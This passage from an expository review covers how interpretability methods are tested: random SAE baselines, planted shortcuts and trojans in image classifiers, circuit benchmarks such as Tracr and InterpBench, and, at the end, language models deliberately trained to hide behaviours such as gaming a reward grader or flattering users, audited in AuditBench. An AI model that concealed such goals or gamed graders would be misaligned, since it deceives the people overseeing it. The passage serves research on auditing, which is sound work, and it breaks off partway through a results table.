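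Real activations have no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues made parts of the SAE random instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each entry is active, and its decoder gives the direction that the entry adds to the rebuilt activation. They fixed the decoder at random directions, fixed the encoder at random weights, or let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They then trained the rest as usual. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model:

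| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing measures how well the single best entry predicts a labelled property, such as whether a review is positive. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In causal editing, researchers swap entries between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still writes that Parisians speak French. The automated interpretability score was 0.87 for the best baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE.

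The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, which somewhat overstates their performance. The scores it cites come from two different baselines. For sparse probing, the baseline with a random decoder scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. For causal editing, the baseline whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

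The baselines also aren't wholly random, because training can still adjust part of each one. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that start. Raising the minimum similarity to the start from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31. Even then, the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the sparse probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These scores therefore depend little on whether the decoder has learned the right directions, which supports the paper's main point. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

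### Replies on behalf of the methods

A random network also computes something, so an explanation of it may be true, as Heap and colleagues point out. If an entry in a random model is active on "Fest", then "active on the word Fest" describes it correctly. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that training had taught the model about festivals. A good score on a random network shows that the score can't support claims about learning.

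Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. For *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia-1B before and after the model itself was trained. The SAEs from the trained model did much better at sparse probing and on a test in which researchers remove a misleading cue. In one version of that test, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. The researchers then delete the SAE entries most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession in a balanced group.

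Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, which fits Heap and colleagues' results. The random model scored higher on another test, which checks whether deleting the entries for one category leaves the others intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that result, because the test measures changes in probe accuracy, which starts lower in the random model.

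These results can be reconciled with those of Korznikov and colleagues. Both studies used sparse probing, but this one randomized the language model, while theirs randomized parts of the SAE. The trained Pythia model's activations contain more of the information that the probes look for. Even without an SAE, a probe on them reached 94% accuracy, against 84% for the random model. Korznikov and colleagues always used a trained language model, so that information was available to every SAE they tested. Sparse probing can therefore be good at detecting whether the language model has learned something but poor at detecting whether the SAE has found the right directions.

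An average can also hide good individual entries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starts and recorded how often each entry of one SAE had a close match in the others. Many entries recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. Deleting stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

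An engineer who finds an SAE entry for the watermark could run the same check. If the entry reappears in SAEs trained from other random starts, it isn't an accident of one start, though its description could still be wrong. An entry that doesn't reappear isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries lie in much the same region of activation space from run to run, so different SAEs may be dividing up the same information in different ways.

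### Circuits, and the choice of what to randomise

Researchers can apply the same hypothesis test to a circuit, with T measuring how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's output. A random language model can't perform the task, so its circuits can reproduce only arbitrary outputs. If these circuits pass, the standard is too easy to meet. Méloux and colleagues report that even small random networks yield several incompatible explanations. Flexible alignment maps also succeeded on random language models.

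Another option is to keep the trained network and draw random circuits of the same size, as Mahale did when comparing statements about GPT-2. If 4 of 100 random circuits do at least as well as the proposed one, p is again 5/101. A low p-value shows that the chosen parts matter more than most, but not that they are the whole mechanism. If the network that outputs max(A, B) were large, a circuit containing only A would beat nearly all random circuits, even though B carries the same signal.

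The right baseline therefore depends on the claim:

| Random part | Claim under test | Meaning of an equally good score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for a probe | The probe reads the property from the activations | The probe may have memorised the answers |
| Weights of the network | Training produced the finding | The input and the network's design may be enough |
| Embedding of each word, every time it occurs | The description of an SAE entry fits a real pattern | The scoring may reward any description |
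| Encoder or decoder of an SAE | The SAE learned the right entries | The score doesn't depend on what that part learned |
| Choice of parts in a circuit | These parts matter more than others | Many circuits of that size would do |

Researchers can also test the score itself on SAEs whose quality is already known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data to compare trained SAEs with random ones, with an SAE whose decoder directions have been shuffled among its entries, and with a perfect SAE built from the true features. A useful score should put the perfect SAE at the top and the random and shuffled ones at the bottom. If a trained SAE scores about the same as a random one but the perfect SAE scores far higher than both, the score works and the trained SAE is at fault. If all three score about the same, the score is at fault.

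## Classifiers trained to rely on a known shortcut

To measure how often an explanation method is right about trained networks, which random baselines can't show, researchers alter the training data so that a network can succeed only by using a feature they chose. They confirm that the trained network uses this feature, then check whether the method reports it. Because they already know the network relies on the feature, they can count a failure to report it as the method's error.

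### Making sure the network uses the feature

Even if every positive scan in the training data carries a watermark, the network might still diagnose from the lungs, and an attribution that ignored the watermark would then be right. This problem affected an early test by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They placed every photographed bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. Their network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal present, so they treated an attribution map that highlighted only the background as the correct explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone, so high accuracy on the backgrounds doesn't show that a network relies only on them.

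Zhou and colleagues avoid this by first making the original labels unreliable. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content of the images then has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

Next they alter the images according to the new labels, for example by stamping a watermark on every image now labelled positive. Any network whose expected accuracy exceeds p* must be using the alteration. If r = 0.5 in the pneumonia example, a coin toss decides each scan's label, so the lungs carry no information about the label. A network that still gets 95% of 200 test scans right is using the watermark, because guessing would score that high less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

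Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested reliance on a shortcut more directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a feature in one class of images. They then took images without the feature that the network assigned to other classes, added the feature, and counted how often the network switched to the class linked to it. They considered a network to rely on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and to be normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every feature they tested.

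### How much of the attribution falls on the shortcut

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, with r = 0.5 and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these they computed

Attr% = (sum of |attribution| in the altered region) / (sum of |attribution| in the whole image)

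and argued that it should be close to 100%. None of the five saliency methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40%. Its success depended heavily on the alteration. Zhou and colleagues report 82% for watermarks, which covered 31% of the image, but only 47% for blurring, which covered 36%. LIME averaged 49% over all alterations.

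The altered region has to include places where a missing mark is evidence of the class. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by the empty top edge, so a map that highlights that edge is correct.

A target of 100% may still be too strict for subtle alterations. A network may compare a patch with the rest of the image to judge whether the patch is blurred or unusually bright. Pixels outside the patch then improve the prediction even though they contain no information about the label by themselves, like the patient's age in Haufe and colleagues' blood pressure example. This may explain part of the shortfall for blurring. It is a less convincing explanation for watermarks, on which the five methods averaged only 56%.

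The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They first tested attention, in which a network gives each word a weight before combining the words. Many people read these weights as an explanation. The network was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles, but the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention.

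Rationale models, in which one component selects some of the words and another classifies the review from those words alone, did much better. Nearly all of them picked out the articles almost perfectly. The researchers then made the test harder by linking only the articles in one half of each review to the label and choosing those in the other half at random. Some models now selected irrelevant articles and missed relevant ones. The classifying component sees only the selected words but can ignore some of them, so even these explanations can include words that had no effect on the classification.

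### Inputs that cannot affect the output

Researchers can also build the network, rather than change the data, so that part of the input can't affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) do this in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, with a setup they call DiFull. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, run each one separately through the network's convolutional layers, and give each its own final classifier. The score for the top-left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three, and any attribution to them is false. To make the test harder, they put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner.

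GradCAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It gives each grid of activations a single weight for the whole image, so if a grid responds to dogs, GradCAM highlights both dogs in an image even when only one affects the network's output. On a chest X-ray with two similar markers, GradCAM might highlight both when the network uses only one.

Gradient-based methods, including guided backpropagation, scored almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. But guided backpropagation can give nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, so a good DiFull score shows that a method doesn't highlight disconnected pixels, not that it is free of other errors. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the score also can't show whether a method highlights the right pixels within the photograph that does affect the output.

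### False alarms

A method that highlights every watermark would find every planted one, so researchers must also test it on trained networks that ignore the watermark. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2022 with X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only a planted hospital tag, using SSIM, for which 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the results on tagged images:

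| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores were often nearly as high for networks that ignored the tag as for networks that used it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map looked more like a map of the tag when the network was ignoring the tag than when it was using it. Someone who read only the columns for networks that used the tag could conclude that the methods work and that guided backpropagation is the best of them.

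Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a similar problem in classifiers of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats for one set of networks, on half of each for a second, and on no images for a third. Only the first set could use the watermark as a shortcut, and those networks did, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the animal. The researchers then divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For all five attribution methods, whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variance in this ratio, while how the network had been trained explained at most 3%.

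The maps resembled the output of an edge filter, and Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features attract attribution whatever the network has learned. The evidence for this is weaker because they used absolute values, which discard the sign, and the sign was often what changed in the randomisation tests. The networks that had never seen a watermark also did somewhat worse on watermarked images, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87 instead of 0.90. A map that highlights the watermark for those networks may therefore correctly show that it affects the output, though it would still mislead anyone who took it as evidence of a learned shortcut. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class provide clearer evidence for the conclusion, since their AUC stayed at about 0.89 whether or not the watermark was present.

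Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any planned method on networks that are guaranteed to use a known feature. These results suggest including networks that ignore it as well. Suppose an engineer trains 20 pneumonia networks on scans where the watermark predicts the label and 20 on scans where it is equally common in both classes. If the map flags the watermark in 18 of the first group and 15 of the second, the hit rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 75%. (These numbers are invented.) With the earlier starting figure of 10%, a flag raises the chance of a shortcut only to

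0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 12%.

### Other kinds of bug

A method that finds shortcuts may be useless for other faults. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of bug:

| Bug | How they created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Birds against sky, dogs against bamboo | Maps emphasised the background |
| Wrong training labels | Flipped 10% of the labels | Maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained with the right labels (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
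| Lost weights | Replaced learned weights with random ones, starting at the output | Guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly responded to changes in the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or everyday objects | Maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing, though they ranked the pixels very differently |

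The success with backgrounds is less certain than it looks, even apart from the doubt about what the network used. The study compared each method's maps with a plain mask of the background and with a second picture partly based on the method's own map of the background without the animal. Every method scored high for similarity to the second picture, from 0.78 to 0.98, but this may show only that each method is consistent with itself. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of an image, scored 0.98 against the second picture but only 0.075 against the plain mask.

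### Trojans and simple baselines

A trojan is a planted association between a specific trigger and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. Four used a small pasted picture as the trigger, such as a smiley that made the classifier label any image "bullfrog". Four used the style of the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. For the last four, the researchers relabelled photographs that already contained a certain object, so that the classifier learned, for instance, to label photographs containing a fork "cicada".

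Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images with pasted triggers, measuring how well each map correlated with the trigger's position. They used an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures the change in the output, consistently beat the baseline. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average. They warn that occlusion is known to struggle with very small features, very large ones, and combinations of features.

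Attribution had an unrealistic advantage here because the test images already contained the trigger. An engineer without such images would have nothing to compute a map for. Feature synthesis methods don't need them, because they generate pictures that strongly produce a chosen output. The team tested nine of these methods, including two of their own, by showing each set of pictures to 100 people and asking them to identify the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and even with the best methods, people were right less than half the time on average. None of the methods was reliably useful for triggers based on style. Showing the pictures from all nine methods together worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

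### What people conclude from the maps

An accurate attribution map helps only if people act on it. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. They firmly rejected networks that had been trained on wrong labels, had randomised top layers or were given unfamiliar inputs, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The network that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, depending on which of three attribution methods was used. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the network anyway. The researchers note that people who can't judge the predictions themselves might pay more attention to the maps.

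The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues asked whether knowing about possible shortcuts helps. Its 200 participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none:

- SmoothGrad maps
- a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction
- TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user names, such as a tag

Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave the network with a shortcut a median rating of 3 whichever kind of explanation they saw, compared with 4 when they saw none. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The ranking of training images also lowered the sound network's median rating to 3, so some of this caution was indiscriminate. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the network with a shortcut, giving it a median rating of 2.

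In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) put the fault in the explanation rather than in the model. They asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most saw predictions from the same good network. Some of them also saw that network's integrated gradients map, while others saw random blobs near the edge of the picture or a map from a different network trained on photographs whose background brightness revealed the age.

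Seeing the network's predictions reduced the average error in people's age guesses from 10.0 years to 8.4. Adding the network's own map gave 8.0, the wrong network's map 8.5 and the random blobs 8.7, but none of the differences between explanations was statistically significant. The faulty maps also did not significantly reduce trust, measured by how close people's guesses were to the network's. A moderate effect is still possible, since the random blobs could have moved guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the predictions. People rated the blobs 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the network's own maps. One participant said the network did badly at finding faces "but the ages sound mostly correct".

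Ignoring the maps did these participants little harm, because the network was sound. The same habit is dangerous when a network is right for a bad reason, such as a shortcut that works on every scan in the test set, because the predictions look fine and the map may be the only sign of the problem.

### Partly learned, subtle and unsuspected shortcuts

A network can learn a planted feature only partly, so a low attribution score is hard to interpret. In Casper and colleagues' experiment, the network labeled images containing a fork "cicada" only 30.8% of the time, while the pasted pictures triggered their target labels at least 92% of the time. If a method assigns the fork a low score, that score may correctly reflect a weak association.

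Researchers can instead vary the strength of the shortcut and check whether the attribution changes with it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains 11 classifiers, each with a coloured block added to a different share of the training images, from 0% to 100%. It uses a gap in accuracy to measure how much more each classifier relies on the block than on the real content of the image.

Zhou and colleagues instead varied r, the reliability of the original labels. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right. The watermark alone gives an accuracy of 1, the original content alone at most 0.8, and guessing 0.5. The Shapley value of the watermark is then at least ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, so the watermark should get at least 70% of the credit. As r rose, SHAP gave watermarks less credit, as expected, but most other combinations of method and alteration showed no such trend.

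The network may also learn something that merely accompanies the planted feature. Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of their pasted pictures because the network could otherwise have learned to respond to a sharp edge instead of a smiley. The difference matters little for a saliency map, since the edge and the smiley are in the same place. It matters more for a method that names concepts, because "sharp edges" could be the correct answer but look like a failure.

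Planted shortcuts are often cruder than natural ones, so tests that use them can make explanation methods look worse or better than they would in practice. Zhou and colleagues note that their alterations create artefacts, so the methods' problems may be less severe on natural data. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real bugs. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, every attribution method struggled with a subtle shortcut, a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

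Finding an unknown shortcut is harder than checking for a planted one, because whoever plants a shortcut knows what to look for. Some newer methods try to find shortcuts without knowing in advance what they are. One, called SpRAy, clusters the attribution maps of many images, so a cluster of maps that highlight the corner might reveal a watermark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy with planted shortcuts and little training data. The method struggled with complex features and when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label. SpRAy also depends on the underlying maps, so if they highlight every watermark, the cluster could appear even when the network ignores the mark.

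*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and statistically compares the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. Comparing models could help discount edges that would stand out in any network's attribution map. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images, and report that this exposed planted patches that ordinary attribution missed.

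Researchers still mostly test such methods on shortcuts they planted themselves. The hospital's engineer could test a method on a white watermark, but would learn little about how it handles a shortcut inside the chest, such as a chest tube.

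## Networks built to run a known algorithm

Researchers who plant a shortcut know what the network relies on, but not how it computes its answer. Two pneumonia networks could both use the watermark, one through a single group of neurons and the other through two redundant groups. To check a method meant to find circuits, researchers need networks whose internal steps they also know. They can write the weights from a program or train a network to follow a given algorithm.

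### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each symbol in its input. Attention layers move information between positions in the input, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers compute new information at each position separately. Every layer reads from the lists and adds its results to them.

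Tracr's input language, RASP, has instructions that match these layers. One kind changes the value at each position, which is a job for an MLP. Another selects certain positions and averages a value over them, which is a job for attention. A three-line program computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives each position a 1 if it holds an "x" and a 0 otherwise.
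2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

The compiled network has four layers. On the input "x a c x", they write these values:

| Layer | Variable | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | none | | | | |
| First MLP | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
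| Second attention layer | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second MLP | none | | | | |

At the third position, the second attention layer gives each of the first three symbols a weight of 1/3 and computes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. Two layers do nothing and are there only because attention layers and MLPs must alternate. The correct circuit therefore runs from the symbols through the first MLP and the second attention layer to the output, with the positions also feeding into that attention layer. A method that includes either idle layer in the circuit has made an error.

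Compiled networks are unusually easy to read. This one stores 14 numbers at each position, including one used only for `is_x` and another used only for `frac_prevs`. Lindner and colleagues tried to make such networks more realistic by training a compression that stores the variables in fewer numbers. The fraction program worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14.

After compression, a network compiled from a program that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but the program no longer described it exactly. The outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original network. The original had a separate slot for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity.

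### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead made the algorithm part of the training objective. They took the algorithm from a compiled network, assigned each of the algorithm's variables to an attention head or MLP in a new network, and left some heads unassigned. They then trained the new network with interchange interventions.

Let N be the new network, A the algorithm, b and s two inputs, and y the right answer for b. Write N(b; P ← s) for the network's output on b when part P takes its value from s. The method, strict interchange intervention training, minimises three losses:

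behaviour = Loss(N(b), y)

interchange = Loss(N(b; P ← s), A(b; V ← s))

strictness = Loss(N(b; U ← s), y)

P is the part assigned to the algorithm's variable V, and U is an unassigned part. The behaviour loss rewards right answers. The interchange loss requires a swap in the network to have the same effect as the matching swap in the algorithm. The interchange loss already discourages the redundancy in the max(A, B) example. If removing the watermark's signal from A should change the output under the algorithm, this loss penalises a network in which B keeps the output at 1.

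The strictness loss penalises effects from parts outside the intended circuit, which the interchange loss misses. Gupta and colleagues describe a network with three parts that computes 3x + 2, where only one part is supposed to belong to the circuit. Suppose that part computes P = 3x + 2, the others compute Q = x and R = −x, and the output is the sum of all three. The output is always right, and replacing P with its value from another input also gives the expected result, because Q and R still cancel. But if x = 1 and Q takes its value from x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, which the strictness loss penalises. Q and R therefore affect the output even though the answer key leaves them out, so a method that correctly reported them would be marked wrong.

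InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Writing programs by hand is slow, so many come from *TracrBench*, a collection written with the help of language models. For the last 69 networks added, Gupta and colleagues swapped several randomly chosen unassigned parts at once, because parts swapped one at a time can learn to compensate for each other.

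In the 16 main networks, swapping one part outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and in 12 of them the largest effect rounded to zero. Without the strictness loss, parts outside the circuit often had large effects. The new networks also looked more like ordinary ones than the compiled networks did. On one task, the KL divergence between a network's weights and those of an ordinary network was 0.16 for the new network and 6.87 for the compiled one. Identical distributions would give zero. However, similar weights are only weak evidence of similar organisation.

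Other interventions gave less clear results. Setting a single part outside the circuit to zero changed every output of one network. A part that adds the same amount for every input passes the strictness test, because swapping its value between inputs changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes that amount. Replacing a part with its average value avoids this problem, and doing this to one part at a time had almost no effect. But when Gupta and colleagues averaged all the parts outside the circuit at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it fell to 0% and 52.5%, although most of the errors behind the 0% were small. They point out that changing many parts together may put a network in an unnatural state. Still, some circuits in the answer key would fail a common test of whether a circuit can do the task alone.

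### Scoring a circuit

A circuit-finding method usually ranks the connections between parts and keeps those above a threshold. With a known circuit, researchers can count its hits and errors:

true positive rate = circuit connections found / all connections in the circuit

false positive rate = other connections reported / all connections outside the circuit

Suppose a network has 210 connections and 10 of them form the circuit. A method might give these counts as its threshold loosens:

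| Connections kept | In the circuit | Outside it | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 210 | 10 | 200 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate and joining the points gives a curve. The area under it is

½(0 + 0.4) × 0.03 + ½(0.4 + 1) × 0.07 + 1 × 0.90 = 0.955.

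This area is the AUC. The method has a high AUC of 0.955, but when it reports a circuit of the right size, six of its ten connections are wrong, so its precision (the share of reported connections that are correct) is only 40%. The false positive rate stays low despite these errors because there are so many connections outside the circuit.

### How the main methods do

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, scored circuits by these two rates, but mostly against circuits that people had worked out by hand. Those circuits are an unreliable standard for comparison, since Gupta and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, some parts outside the accepted circuit for indirect object identification had larger effects than some parts inside it.

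On the 16 main InterpBench networks, they compared ACDC, which tests connections one by one, with three alternatives:

- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients.
- EAP-IG does the same but averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts or connections to keep, with a penalty for keeping many.

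ACDC had a significantly higher AUC than EAP and both versions of subnetwork probing, though the difference was small for the version that selects connections. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly (p = 0.099). Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to show that the two methods are equal.

EAP may have done poorly partly because of how the networks were trained. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every swap test. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path, which is a known remedy for misleadingly small gradients.

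Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the methods on 15 InterpBench networks and a new one. Precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate) are for circuits no larger than the true one. The last column measures how well circuits of ten sizes preserve the network's behaviour, with higher scores better. It gives means, and the other columns give medians:

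| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork probing (parts) | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.861 |

Even the best methods miss about four in ten of the true connections when the circuit is the right size. EAP now beats both versions of subnetwork probing on AUC. This reverses the 2024 result, which therefore depended on the choice of networks or settings.

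The table also shows that preserving behaviour is different from finding the right connections. Subnetwork probing over connections preserves behaviour almost as well as ACDC, but only half the connections it reports are correct. EAP finds more of the true circuit but preserves behaviour worst.

Tan and colleagues also trained a network on 25 cases with known circuits to predict the circuits of unseen networks. Its rank against other methods depended on how they computed the AUC, even though the correct circuits were known. With ten fixed circuit sizes, its median AUC was 0.946, slightly higher than those of ACDC and EAP. With every threshold, as in the table, it scored 0.945 and ranked below ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP.

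In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested CircuitLasso, a method that makes no interventions. It records activations and uses regression to predict each part's activation from a few earlier ones. On 16 InterpBench tasks and indirect object identification, it was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG and took a fraction of the computation.

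This success may be partly due to the benchmark. Ordinary networks carry a lot of unused information, which can mislead a method based on correlations. Strict training tends to make the unassigned parts constant, so there is less of this information. Yin and colleagues also measured accuracy by structural Hamming distance, which counts missed and falsely reported connections. In the worked example, the ten-connection circuit misses six connections and falsely reports six, so it scores 12, which is worse than the 10 for reporting no circuit.

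### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method could do well on these tests by exploiting the compiled networks' tidy layout of variables, which real networks lack. InterpBench networks have more realistic weights, but each performs only one small task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them because the networks have too few features. The largest network in the 2026 comparison had 128 parts and 1,520 possible connections.

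Many of the benchmark's 86 networks are also similar to one another. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of them because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. Many of the programs apply one function to each number, such as squaring it or adding 1, which a single MLP can do. Harder cases are difficult to add. Tan and colleagues tried to train networks on 30 more programs, but 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

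Testing on ordinary language models as well would help. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that MIB, a benchmark Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, does this. But researchers don't already know the correct circuits in ordinary models. They can still measure how well a circuit preserves behaviour, but subnetwork probing did well on that measure while getting half its connections wrong.

Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that can't find the circuit in these small networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails, provided the small networks are easier for it in every way that matters. That may not be true of EAP, because unusually small gradients could have caused its failure in 2024. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that some methods may depend on properties that real networks have and compiled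 ones lack.

A failure is therefore better evidence about large models when its cause would also be present in them. Subnetwork probing is a clearer example of this than EAP. It searches for a small set of connections that preserves the output, but its objective doesn't favour the connections the network actually uses over others that would work as well. A larger network has more of these alternatives, so the problem is unlikely to disappear with size.

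## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

To test whether a method would help someone investigate a full language model, researchers use model organisms, which are language models trained to have a particular hidden behaviour. Here the researchers plant a behaviour instead of a set of connections. An investigator who doesn't know the behaviour examines the model and describes what they find, and the researchers compare that description with the planted behaviour.

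### Planting a behaviour and scoring the search

Marks and colleagues ran a blind game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the program that grades answers during training, and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so later studies often use a language model as the investigator. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

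AuditBench is a set of 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. The milder form of this training used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger form also used answers that did reveal it, as examples of what to avoid. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of training data and concealment training.

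The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
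| Many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
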